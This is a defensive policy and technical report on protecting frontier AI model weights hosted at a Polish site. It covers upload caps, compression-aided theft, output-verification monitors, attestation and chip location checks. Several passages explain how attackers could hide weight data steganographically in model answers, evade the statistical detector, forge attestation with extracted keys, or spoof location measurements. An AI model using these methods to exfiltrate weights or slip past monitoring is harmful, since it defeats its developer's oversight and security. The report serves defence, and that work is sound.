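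The gap is larger for control over software. Under CM-7(5), servers must block every program that the host has not approved. ISO 27001 calls for secure procedures for installing software on working systems, and a company might meet this by having a manager sign a form. The server could still run anything an intruder copied onto it. Closing the gap takes engineering work, because the host has to identify every legitimate program and keep the list current.

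NIST publishes tables that match its controls to requirements in other frameworks and standards. These tables help an assessor find relevant evidence, but a match means only that two requirements address similar topics. A foreign certificate does not solve the AI-specific problems either, since the Foundation for American Innovation found largely the same gaps across the standards it examined.

European certificates can also have political conditions that conflict with American ones. France's SecNumCloud label limits ownership by companies from outside the EU, so an American cloud company cannot get it for a service it controls. Paragraph 8 of the 2025 standard favored operators from the United States and its closest allies. No host can satisfy both a customer that insists on SecNumCloud and a developer that insists on an American operator.

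BIS did not provide for accepting a foreign certificate in place of FedRAMP High. A developer could be more flexible without lowering its requirements by accepting recent ISO or C5 test results where they cover the same systems and the same control, and having its own assessor test the rest.

### Assessments after FedRAMP's 2026 changes

A Polish host would struggle to get a FedRAMP High certificate. Elevate Consult's *FedRAMP Controls* explains that this level is open only to providers sponsored by a US government agency. The agency must first approve the service for its own use, and few agencies have a reason to use a data center built for Polish ministries. For High, FedRAMP's *System and Services Acquisition* also requires all federal customer data to stay in places under US jurisdiction. Other controls make little sense for a Polish host, such as the requirement to accept US federal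 employees' identity cards.

The 2025 hosting standard avoided much of this problem. It required an accredited assessor to confirm each year that the site met the controls, but did not require the host to hold a FedRAMP certificate. A contract can do the same and leave out controls that apply only to US government customers.

FedRAMP's new certification route, 20x, needs no agency sponsor, but in 2026 it opened only for the levels below High. *Propelling Change* (FedRAMP, 2026) promises a pilot for High but gives no date. The older route, Rev5, closes to new applicants on 11 June 2027. Unless 20x is open to High-level services by then, new providers will have no way to apply for a High certificate. Existing Rev5 certificates remain active until at least the end of 2028.

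FedRAMP certificates are also less uniform than they used to be. According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, the program has removed most of the values it used to set for the blanks in NIST's controls and now expects providers to choose their own. Two hosts can therefore hold the same certificate but review their access lists at very different intervals. A contract that specifies only "FedRAMP High" no longer settles such details, so the developer should write in the values it wants.

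A FedRAMP consultation document gives the older deadlines for fixing software flaws as 30 days for high-risk flaws, 90 for moderate ones and 180 for low ones, with separate deadlines for flaws that attackers were known to be using. Guo and Tomlinson report that the time between when a flaw is announced and when it is first used in an attack has fallen sharply since 2018. Thirty days is too long for a server that can be reached from the internet and gives access to a restricted model. A limit of two or three days, with permission to disconnect the server if no fix exists, would be more realistic.

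FedRAMP has also replaced providers' action plans for known weaknesses with a list of weaknesses they have accepted. The developer should read that list before it sends the weights. FedRAMP no longer assumes that all customer data is sensitive, and it now expects encryption that meets the US government's FIPS 140 standard only for sensitive data. The contract should therefore state that weights, keys and customer requests are sensitive.

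Assessors set their own prices, and the bill depends heavily on how much of the site the host has to rebuild first. The timing is easier to plan, because FedRAMP requires an independent assessment completed within the previous three months for a High certificate. If the assessment is between three and nine months old, the assessor can review what has changed instead of starting again.

Staff may cost more than the assessment over time. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays and sick leave. A security operations center with two analysts always on duty needs at least eight more people. These costs are much the same for a small Polish site as for a large one, which is a practical reason to put a restricted model in one well-guarded building instead of several.

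## Limiting how model weights can leave the site

An attacker who takes over a server in a well-guarded building can send the weights out over the same network that delivers customers' answers. Paragraph 15(c) of BIS's 2025 hosting standard addresses this by relying on the weights' size, since such a large file takes months or years to leak if data can leave only slowly. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* had argued in 2024 that their size might make weights much easier to secure than most secrets.

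### What paragraph 15(c) required

The host had to store the weights on devices "not used by, or hosting the data of, other organizations". Read literally, this would rule out inference, since a server answering a Polish ministry's request holds the ministry's data. BIS presumably meant that no other tenant should run programs or keep files on those machines, and a contract should use that wording instead.

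Next, the host had to review every interface that someone could use to reach the weights, directly or indirectly, and decide how much data each one needed to send out. At a site outside Warsaw, the list would include the customers' API, the fine-tuning service, the administrators' remote console, the backup system and the link that sends security logs to the developer. Indirect routes are easy to miss. A log server does not need to store the model, but an intruder on an inference server could write pieces of the weights into the logs, which the log server would then send abroad.

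The host had to monitor the output rate of each interface and cap it at what legitimate work required. A console that shows text and status charts might need a few kilobytes a second, so anyone copying a large file through it would quickly hit the cap.

Some interfaces need a data rate high enough to transmit the full weights within six months. For these, the host could limit access to a narrow, well-defined API, such as one for inference or fine-tuning. Such an API might accept a question and return an answer, but have no command for reading a file. The host would also have to review the API thoroughly and secure it against "model extraction attacks".

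BIS applied the six-month test to each interface separately, which leaves a loophole. If six interfaces each sent 100 kilobytes a second, all six would pass for a model of 2 terabytes, but an attacker using them together could copy it in 39 days. The developer should also cap the site's total output. Six months is also short for a model that may stay in service for two years, because a patient thief could stay just below the limit and still get a valuable copy. A better test period would be the time the developer expects the model to remain restricted.

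### The output rate of a working site

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. The whole file could leave the site in six months, or about 15.8 million seconds, at about 127 kilobytes a second. Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at four bytes a token this rate is roughly 32,000 tokens a second.

A site serving 500,000 tokens a second sends out 2 megabytes a second. An attacker who could misuse every byte would copy out the same file in under 12 days. Normal traffic at a large inference site therefore crosses the six-month threshold, and a cap low enough to prevent this would cut off paying customers. A cap still helps somewhat, because it stops a thief from sending data out faster than customer traffic normally leaves. But the API also has to ensure that what leaves is real model output.

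The cap on outgoing data needs to be on a separate device, because an intruder who controls the server could change a limit set there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes groups of chips (128, for example) with fast links to each other and a very slow link to the outside. The slow link can carry text answers but not the data exchanged when several sites train a model together. The paper proposes this for checking treaties that limit AI training, but it would also slow the theft of model weights.

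Anthropic announced limits on outbound traffic in May 2025. It expected them to make stealing model weights very difficult even on badly compromised systems, but only "over time", once it had lowered the limits far enough. To set them, the company also had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. Anthropic's report on these protections lists the limits among measures against non-state attackers, so they are weak evidence that a host could stop an intelligence service.

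### Smaller and compressed weights

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Companies also compress models for everyday use, but their versions have to run quickly and well, whereas a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, then trained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the original training data. The resulting model scored 54.9 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, compared with 56.5 percent for the original. The paper reports 16-fold compression, but these figures give about 14-fold.

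The score of a 7-billion-parameter model fell further, from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about 1.5 bits per parameter, though it also got much less repair training. Brown and colleagues base their suggestion that thieves could compress large models 100-fold or more on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals. They did not test whether the compressed model still worked.

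For the trillion-parameter model, compression changes the arithmetic as follows:

| Form of the weights | Size | Output that crosses the six-month line | Time to leave at 2 megabytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bytes per parameter | 2 terabytes | 32,000 tokens a second | 12 days |
| Compressed 4-fold | 500 gigabytes | 8,000 tokens a second | 3 days |
| Compressed 16-fold | 125 gigabytes | 2,000 tokens a second | 17 hours |
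| Compressed 100-fold | 20 gigabytes | 320 tokens a second | Under 3 hours |

BIS did not specify whether hosts should use the compressed or uncompressed size. A cautious developer would assume 16-fold compression, which puts even a fairly small inference site over the threshold.

These times assume that the thief can use all of the site's output. But a simple filter would detect answers made of raw numbers, so the thief would have to hide the data in normal-looking text (steganography). Brown and colleagues estimate that about a tenth of the text can carry hidden data. The thief would also need accomplices to receive the answers.

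They model an attack on a service with 100 million daily users, in which the thief controls 200,000 accounts. The time needed is the size of the compressed weights divided by the data that all these accounts can smuggle out in a day. For a model with 1.8 trillion parameters, their assumptions give these results:

| Daily output per account | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
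| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

A host that serves only text is much safer than one that also serves images and video. If customers need images or video, the host can generate them on separate servers, so that the machines holding the language model's weights send out only text.

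A site with a short list of known customers is safer too. If a Warsaw site had 10,000 daily users and the thief controlled the same share of them, or 20 accounts, stealing the compressed model through text would take more than 5,000 years. This estimate assumes that each account produces about 10 pages a day. A customer running AI agents around the clock could receive far more, so the host should limit output per customer as well as for the whole site.

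Defenders can also compress the model's answers. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, used a small language model to predict each next token of a chatbot's answer, so that predictable tokens took up almost no space. This reduced the answers to about a tenth of the size of their tokens. At that ratio, 500,000 tokens a second would need about 100 kilobytes a second. The host could compress answers inside the guarded network, expand them at a gateway outside it, and tightly cap the data rate between the two. A thief would then need about two weeks, instead of 17 hours, to send out a 125-gigabyte copy of the weights. But both ends must make exactly the same predictions, and small numerical differences between machines can garble the text.

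The same paper proposes a more extreme design in which the restricted model answers only yes or no to questions from a weaker model, which writes the customer's answer. Ten such answers carry just 10 bits, but the loss of quality is severe. On a very hard set of exam questions that the stronger model could answer and the weaker one could not, ten answers from the stronger model fixed only 7.9 percent of the weaker model's mistakes, even though the stronger model had seen the correct solutions. The weaker model fixed 6.5 percent by answering its own questions. Few customers would pay for a frontier model that improved the results so little.

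### Checking that answers are genuine

Since a busy site has to send out a lot of text, researchers have looked for ways to tell whether the model wrote it. An intruder could hide data by choosing between equally natural words, for example "big" to send a 0 and "large" to send a 1. The text would look normal to readers and most filters.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect weight exfiltration based on how models choose words. A model scores every possible next token, and the software then chooses among them partly at random, using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Given the same model, preceding text and seed, the software should choose the same token again.

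A gateway logs each request with its answer and seed. A separate, isolated server runs a random sample of the logged answers through its own trusted copy of the model and works out which token the software should have chosen at each point. If the site sent "large" where the seed should have produced "big", the server records a mismatch.

Some mismatches occur without an intruder, because chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them. This can change which token is chosen when two are almost tied. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) found that more than 98 percent of tokens still matched. Where they did not, there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives, which leaves an intruder little room to hide data without being detected.

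Rinberg and Karvonen's team measured how much information an attacker could hide in the output tokens of four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. On the largest, an attacker trying not to stand out could send less than 0.5 percent of the information the tokens could otherwise carry. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model from a site that sends out a terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

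A token can carry roughly 17 bits, so 0.5 percent of that is about 0.08 bits. At 500,000 tokens a second, an attacker could extract about 5 kilobytes a second. Extracting the 2-terabyte model would take 12 years at that rate, but a copy compressed 16-fold would take about nine months, and one compressed 100-fold about six weeks. Output checking is a large improvement over a rate cap alone, but a developer should not assume it makes theft too slow to matter.

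Checking 1 percent of answers should add less than 1 percent to the site's computing load, because the checking server can read a finished answer in a single pass, which is typically three to five times as fast as writing it token by token. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. Mathematical proofs that a computation was correct would give stronger assurance, but Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes per token for a model with 7 billion parameters.

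Checking also reveals whether a host is quietly running a cheaper version of the model. Karvonen and colleagues could reliably identify a version cut to 4 bits per parameter from 300 tokens of output. Small changes were harder to detect across different types of chip, so the developer should check outputs using the same chips and software as the host.

### Leaks spread over many answers

A single answer is seldom enough to prove exfiltration. In tests reported in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026), between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so raising an alarm at every mismatch would cause constant false alarms. Rinberg and Karvonen's team had proposed a stricter test for individual tokens but did not specify how to combine the results. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues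 raised an alarm at the first token this test flagged as dangerous, they got false alarms on nearly all series of honest answers and completely missed the simpler of their two attacks.

Their own method adds up evidence across answers. It gives more weight to mismatches where the two leading tokens were far from tied, since rounding rarely explains those. For each of seven thresholds, it keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after every answer by:

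1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains a mismatch above the threshold and 0 otherwise. The value q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain such a mismatch. The value λ, chosen using only earlier answers, sets how strongly the score reacts. On honest traffic, the multiplier averages 1 or less, so the score has no tendency to grow. The system raises an alarm when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. The chance of this happening on honest traffic is at most 1 in 200, however long the monitoring lasts. Allowing for errors in estimating q brings the total risk of a false alarm to 1 percent.

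In the simpler attack, the intruder does not know the seed and so cannot tell which token the checker expects. The method caught this attack in every simulated series on all four models, after a median of 6 to 14 answers.

An intruder who knows the seed can choose to hide data only where two tokens are almost tied, which is slower but much harder to detect. On one model with 32 billion parameters, the method caught every leak of about 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On another with 30 billion, it caught no leaks within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. The second model produced more mismatches even without a leak, which made leaks harder to detect. A developer therefore has to test the method on the model and software it plans to host, and nobody has published such a test on a frontier model.

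At 0.030 bits per token, a 125-gigabyte copy would take about two years to leave the example site, even if the thief could read every answer. Small secrets are a bigger concern, because a 256-bit encryption key would fit into about 8,400 tokens, or perhaps a dozen long answers. Someone who had already stolen an encrypted backup could then decrypt it, so the host should keep backup keys off the servers that answer customers.

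### Running the checks at a foreign site

Output checking works only if the intruder cannot control the checks. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) assume that the log is complete, that nobody can alter it, and that the intruder cannot predict which answers the server will check. Customers and the inference server must also be unable to influence the seed. An intruder who could try many seeds might find one that produced a genuine answer containing the hidden message, and that answer would pass the check. An intruder can also encode data in the timing or length of answers. The host can limit this by sending text at a steady pace and padding it to standard lengths.

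The developer could run the checks most safely in the United States, where it already has the weights and the operator's staff cannot interfere. But the checking server needs the full text of the requests and answers it samples, and Polish ministries may want to keep that text in the country. A checking server in Warsaw would allow this but would require another copy of the weights. The developer's own staff should then run the server in a separate locked room, with an outgoing link that can carry only brief alarm messages.

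The checks also have to be fast. At 2 megabytes a second, an intruder who did not care about detection could send out a 125-gigabyte copy in 17 hours, so a weekly report would come too late. The site should automatically slow or stop a suspicious server while someone investigates. For its most sensitive models, it could hold every answer until the checking server has approved it, though customers would wait longer.

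If a copy of the weights is stolen, the developer will want to know where it came from. Brown and colleagues tested a hidden mark in the weights that can record the site and date. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. Marking the Warsaw and Virginia copies differently would still be worthwhile, because it takes little time and could settle a dispute between the developer and the host.

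### Imitation through distillation

None of these measures prevents distillation, which means training a new model to imitate another model's answers. The imitation learns only from the answers its developer could obtain, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the original model, including abilities that its safeguards normally block. According to Brown and colleagues, imitations typically perform much worse than the original but can still be valuable to a rival.

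Distillation needs little data compared with the size of the weights. A set of 200,000 answers of 500 tokens each comes to about 400 megabytes, which the example site sends out in just over three minutes. All of them would pass output checking, because the model generated them.

It is unclear from BIS's phrase "model extraction attacks" whether the host had to prevent this too. Researchers use similar terms for attacks that only send questions to a model, and Brown and colleagues cite one that recovered the exact final layer of a model through its API. A host can block some of these attacks by hiding the model's internal probabilities, but it cannot fully prevent distillation while selling useful answers. A contract should therefore treat weight theft and distillation as separate risks with separate duties.

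Most defenses against distillation control who can use the model and how. Rinberg and colleagues (2025) recommend limiting how much each user can ask and restricting the settings that make answers more varied. The host can also verify customers' identities, which is easier when the customers are a few Polish ministries than when the service is open to anonymous users. But someone trying to copy the model may spread requests across accounts in Warsaw, Virginia and several cloud platforms. Only the developer can detect that pattern, and only if the Polish host is allowed to share enough information about its customers.

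## Encrypting the weights and checking the hardware remotely

Output limits slow down an intruder who has already reached the weights. Encryption can keep the operator from reading the weights stored and running on its own machines. This requires confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is working on it, and remote attestation, in which a chip sends a signed report of its hardware and software to a remote party. If both work as intended, a company in Warsaw can run an American model that its own administrators cannot read. But in 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server, as the host has, can defeat some of this protection.

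### A secure start-up, step by step

Suppose the operator has just switched on a server outside Warsaw. Its drives hold the encrypted weights, and the developer keeps the key in California.

1. The server starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off software environment. The main processor encrypts the environment's memory, so the operator's administrative software cannot read it. The graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of the model's arithmetic, start in a matching protected mode.
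2. The developer's key server sends a random number that it will never use again. The reply has to include this number, so nobody can pass off last month's report as today's.
3. The processor and the GPUs measure the firmware and software they are running, which produces a short digital fingerprint of each. They sign the results with secret keys tied to the individual chips.
4. The developer, or a service it trusts, checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of approved versions.
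5. If everything matches, the key server encrypts the weights' key so that only this one environment can open it, and sends it to Warsaw.
6. Software inside the environment decrypts the weights in protected memory and passes them to the GPUs over an encrypted connection.

Nvidia runs a service that carries out the fourth step for its own chips. Nvidia says the service compares a chip's measurements with reference values that the company generates when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or fail. Intel has a similar service and considers it safer to check the processor and the GPU together, because a GPU relies on the processor to manage the data it receives. Intel's service can forward the GPU's measurements to Nvidia, but the developer then trusts two chipmakers as well as the host.

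The developer also needs its own rules for releasing the key. For example, Nvidia's chips have a debugging mode that removes some of the protection. The signed report shows when this mode is on, and the key server should then refuse to send the key.

A frontier model needs many GPUs, so the protection has to cover all of them together. Nvidia offers a mode that does this for servers with eight H100 or H200 GPUs and the four switches that connect them. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so a 2-terabyte model would not fit. According to Nvidia's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protection to a whole rack. Its 72 GPUs have enough memory for a model of this size.

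This protection used to slow models down noticeably. Nvidia now reports very little slowdown on its Blackwell chips, based on tests with Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen 3.5. Because Nvidia sells the chips and ran the tests itself, a developer should repeat them with its own model before promising customers a particular speed.

### What the operator can still see and do

The operator can no longer read the weights or the customers' requests, but it controls nearly everything else. It can switch the server off, unplug it from the network, or copy the encrypted file, although the copy is useless without the key. It can also watch the traffic, so it could tell if the Polish defense ministry sent a request at three in the morning and got a very long answer, even though it couldn't read either one. Nvidia's security white paper also covers less obvious clues, including the counters that record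 a chip's performance.

The developer cannot stop a running model just by withholding the key, because a server that has decrypted the weights no longer needs it. The developer has to build the inference software to request new permission periodically and shut down if none arrives. The software also needs a clock that the operator cannot set back.

The length of each permission is a compromise. If it lasts 24 hours, a site cut off by a broken undersea cable can keep serving customers for up to a day, but so can a site whose operator has decided to ignore the developer. Any server that restarts during the outage cannot get its key, which weakens one of the few practical arguments for a local copy. The developer could put a second key server in Frankfurt, which would help with a broken cable, but an order like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 would bind the developer there too.

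### What a signed report proves

Attestation identifies chips, firmware and software, but a developer has to get most of what it wants to know about a site from other sources. People sometimes mistake attestation for proof that a whole site is secure.

| What the developer wants to know | What the signed report can show |
|---|---|
| Whether the chip is genuine | Yes, unless someone has extracted its secret key |
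| Whether it is running approved firmware and software | Yes, for the moment of the check |
| Whether the approved software has flaws | Nothing; someone has to review and test the software |
| Whether the chip is in Poland | Nothing by itself; signal delay can give a rough answer |
| Who is in the server room | Nothing; this takes guards, cameras and entry records |
| Who the customer is and what they want | Nothing; this takes identity checks and usage logs |

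This protection probably fails most often because of flaws in approved software. An attacker who finds such a flaw in the program that answers customers can get inside the protected environment with an ordinary-looking request. The next signed report may still pass because the program's files have not changed, so the site also needs limits on what can leave it.

Customers can use attestation as well. Before sending anything, a Polish ministry could check that the server is running a version of the software that deletes requests after answering them. A matching fingerprint only shows that the server is running the expected version, so someone the ministry trusts would first have to read the code to confirm that it deletes requests.

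Outsiders also have trouble checking the protection itself. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes a design that researchers had to piece together from scattered and incomplete information. Only the module that connects the GPU to the operating system was open source, and the researchers could only make informed guesses about some of the other parts. They reported the security problems they found to Nvidia. A developer planning to protect a restricted model with this technology should ask Nvidia for more information than the public gets, and is a large enough customer to do so.

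### The host's physical access

Most of this technology is designed to protect cloud customers from the provider's software and from other tenants. It protects much less against someone with tools, time and unsupervised physical access to the machine.

The clearest demonstration is *TEE.fail*, which researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the firm Synkhronix disclosed in 2025. They attached a device made from cheap, widely available electronics to a server and recovered secret keys from the protections built into recent Intel and AMD processors. SecurityWeek reports that the method requires physical access and can also bypass Nvidia's GPU protections.

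The stolen keys include those that sign attestation reports. With one of them, an attacker could send the developer in California a valid-looking report from an unprotected machine. The developer's key server would then release the key that decrypts the weights, and the attacker could read them. One forged report is enough, because the developer cannot take the decryption key back once the attacker has used it.

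SC Media reported that neither Intel nor AMD intended to issue mitigations. Nvidia's protection is also not designed to resist advanced attacks by people with physical access, as Tee and Happel (2026) note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, citing the company's own documentation. The chipmakers' position is reasonable for most of their customers, since a cloud company is unlikely to take its own servers apart to read a retailer's payroll. But a frontier model would justify far more effort, and at a foreign site the local government could order the operator to let a specialist in.

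In 2026, preventing attackers from extracting keys from chips was still an unsolved problem. Tee and Happel treat such extraction as a current threat and look for ways to avoid storing keys. Scher and Thiergart had already warned in 2024 that existing AI chips might not withstand attacks by well-funded states.

To make such an attack harder, the developer should record the identity of every processor and GPU when the server arrives, and release decryption keys only to machines with those chips. Attestation normally shows that a chip is genuine, but not that the developer approved it. Without this extra check, an attacker could buy a similar server, extract its keys at leisure and use them to impersonate the Warsaw site.

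An attacker could still tamper with the approved machines. Fitting equipment inside a server will usually mean switching it off, and the server will need the key again when it restarts. After an unexplained restart, the key server should therefore withhold the key until someone the developer trusts has looked inside the machine. Restarts are common at AI sites because hardware fails so often, so these inspections will cost money, and staff will be tempted to approve restarts without them.

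With these precautions, confidential computing is a good defense against a bribed administrator at a keyboard, and it helps if police carry away a server. It may only delay an intelligence service that can spend a day with a running server. A developer that needs SL4 protection should therefore never accept encryption as a reason for fewer guards or weaker doors.

### Estimating where a chip is

A chip on the approved list could still leave the country. The usual proposal for detecting this is delay-based location verification, which IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* set out in 2024. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the reply takes to arrive. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. IAPS found the method much less precise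 than GPS but harder to fake.

Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km in a millisecond, which gives a simple formula:

maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2 × 200 km

If a landmark in Warsaw receives the signed reply after 4 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 km away. That rules out Moscow, which is about 1,150 km from Warsaw, and Shanghai, from which a reply through fiber would take at least 80 milliseconds. The chip could still be in the Russian city of Kaliningrad, about 280 km from Warsaw, or in Brest, Belarus, which is even closer.

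If a second landmark, in Wrocław, gets its reply after 3.6 milliseconds, the chip must also be within 360 km of Wrocław. That rules out Kaliningrad and Brest, which are both about 460 km from there. The area where the two circles overlap still includes much of Poland and the Czech city of Ostrava. A regulator can therefore tell that the chip has not gone to Russia, but not whether someone has moved it to a different building in Warsaw.

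The 200 km figure also slightly favors the developer. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an attacker with a fast enough link could be farther away than the formula allows. At 300 km per millisecond, the two circles grow to 600 and 540 km, and Kaliningrad is again a possible location. The developer would need more landmarks or faster replies to exclude it.

Congestion and the time the chip spends signing can only make the circles larger. An honest site in Warsaw may therefore fail to prove that it is in Poland, but a chip in Shanghai cannot appear to be in Warsaw by replying late. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses several attacks on the check. An attacker might hide a chip's position by sending its replies on a detour, use faster connections to make it seem closer, or take over a landmark server and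 falsify the measurements. The paper recommends a central register of chips with their approved locations, and dense networks of landmarks near countries where smuggling is likely.

The measuring stations used as landmarks can have the wrong registered location even without an attacker. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes a test in which 169 stations responded, and one reported a round trip of under a millisecond although its registered location was too far away for that to be physically possible. Someone had probably registered the wrong coordinates. The method discards a station whose measurements conflict with the others' in this way, but this requires many other stations.

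A stolen signing key is a more serious problem, because the owner could move the chip to China and have an ordinary computer in Warsaw answer the challenges with the chip's key. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by tiny manufacturing differences that nobody can copy into another machine. Their program makes many parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Each challenge includes a new number that changes the race, so a recorded answer cannot be reused.

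The test covered 480 runs on 24 Nvidia H200 GPUs. A single run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better match of two runs produced no errors. Those are good results for a first attempt, but 24 chips is very few compared with the millions in use. Nobody knows yet whether the fingerprints stay the same as a chip ages or warms up, or whether an attacker could simulate them.

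Timing is also a problem because each run took about 2.9 seconds. An attacker who made it 1 percent faster would save 29 milliseconds, enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km and back, which is more than the distance from Warsaw to Lisbon. Tee and Happel recognize that a program whose running time varies or can be improved would let someone hide that a chip had been moved. For now, the fingerprint is more convincing as a way to recognize a chip than as part of a distance measurement.

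Chips can also monitor one another. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes systems that are sold together and regularly check that their neighbors are still there. These checks do not show where the systems are, but a thief would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. This would suit a model host rather well, since the developer would want to know if even one server went missing.

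### Products and prototypes

Location checks are cheap by the standards of the chip industry. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found signal-delay checks more cost-effective than physical inspections and recommends combining the checks with a small number of inspections.

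Developers have demonstrated a rudimentary version on Nvidia's H100 chips. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says the method works by ruling out places that are too far away, which is all the example above does. Companies have also begun to sell it. GeoComply's *Location verification for export controls* advertises a delay-based product for data centers, arguing that looking up an internet address is not reliable enough.

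The most important product is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, which the company made generally available in May 2026. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's AI chips can reportedly be tracked*, relaying a Reuters report from December 2025, described how the software would estimate a chip's country from its communication delay with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented it mainly as a way for data centers to monitor their equipment. A program on each server collects information such as temperature and errors, and the service checks the chips' integrity daily or on demand. The integrity check supports Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, while older Hopper chips, such as the H100, get only the monitoring.

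On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to companies that specialize in AI computing and that the tool already covered more than 100,000 GPUs. The tool lets these companies show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) notes that Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start or exactly how audits would check locations. The rule might cover a local Polish cloud company but not a data center run by one of the large general cloud providers.

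Fleet Intelligence works best with honest owners, because smugglers would not install it. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* cites TechCrunch's finding that the program cannot identify smuggled chips by itself. A chip's failure to report would be suspicious only if somebody had a list of chips that were supposed to report. The same article describes the kind of case that worries Washington, in which Blackwell servers reportedly turned up in Shanghai although their manufacturer, Gigabyte, said it had shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

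It is less clear what Nvidia learns. TechCrunch reported that the tool does not provide data directly to Nvidia, but Nvidia says the program sends its measurements to a cloud service that Nvidia manages. The program cannot change the server's settings, and its code is open for inspection. A host with a restricted model should still find out what data leaves the site and who can see it. A site with no internet connection could not use the service in this form.

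### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would make location checks compulsory for advanced chips before companies export them. The original bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "chip security mechanisms that implement location verification", as quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026.

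It then entered negotiations over the annual defense bill. By November the Senate's version included it, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final text. This greatly increases its chances, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century. It was not yet law as of 4 December.

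The final version of the bill will probably give companies some choice. Eastland describes a requirement for either location tracking or inventory monitoring. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the bill would accept inspections or sworn statements instead of a signal from the chip. A sworn statement is much easier to fake than a signal delay, so the bill could pass without giving model developers better evidence than they have now.

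The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. He says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed it. But Nvidia now requires some customers to use a location tool, so it is hard to argue that the idea is unworkable.

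Other critics, including the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, argue that compulsory location features would create new weaknesses in the systems that use the chips, including those of US allies. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that it does not require anything that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This answers the fear that Washington could switch off a Polish data center, but a feature that only reports a location can still have a flaw that lets an attacker in. For a server hosting a restricted model, the risk seems manageable if the feature can only sign a short reply to a challenge, and unnecessary if it needs broad access to the machine.

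Foster plans to go further next year with a bill that would require each advanced chip to have a license to operate and to verify that license before connecting. Governments alarmed by the June 2026 shutdown will probably like this much less than a location check.

None of these measures would directly protect model weights, because someone can copy a model in Warsaw without moving the chip. The location data would go to US authorities, so a developer that wants it has to ask for it in its contract with the host.

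### Sealed enclosures and hardware-enabled guarantees

The chips resist physical attack poorly, so some researchers want to put a stronger barrier around them. Seals and switches on a server's casing can show that someone has opened it. A better device would also erase its secrets before the intruder could read them. Banks already protect their keys this way, using small sealed computers called hardware security modules. A developer could put one in Warsaw to hold the weights' key, so that the site could restart while the connection to California was down. But once the module released the key to an ordinary AI server, the weights would have only that server's protection.

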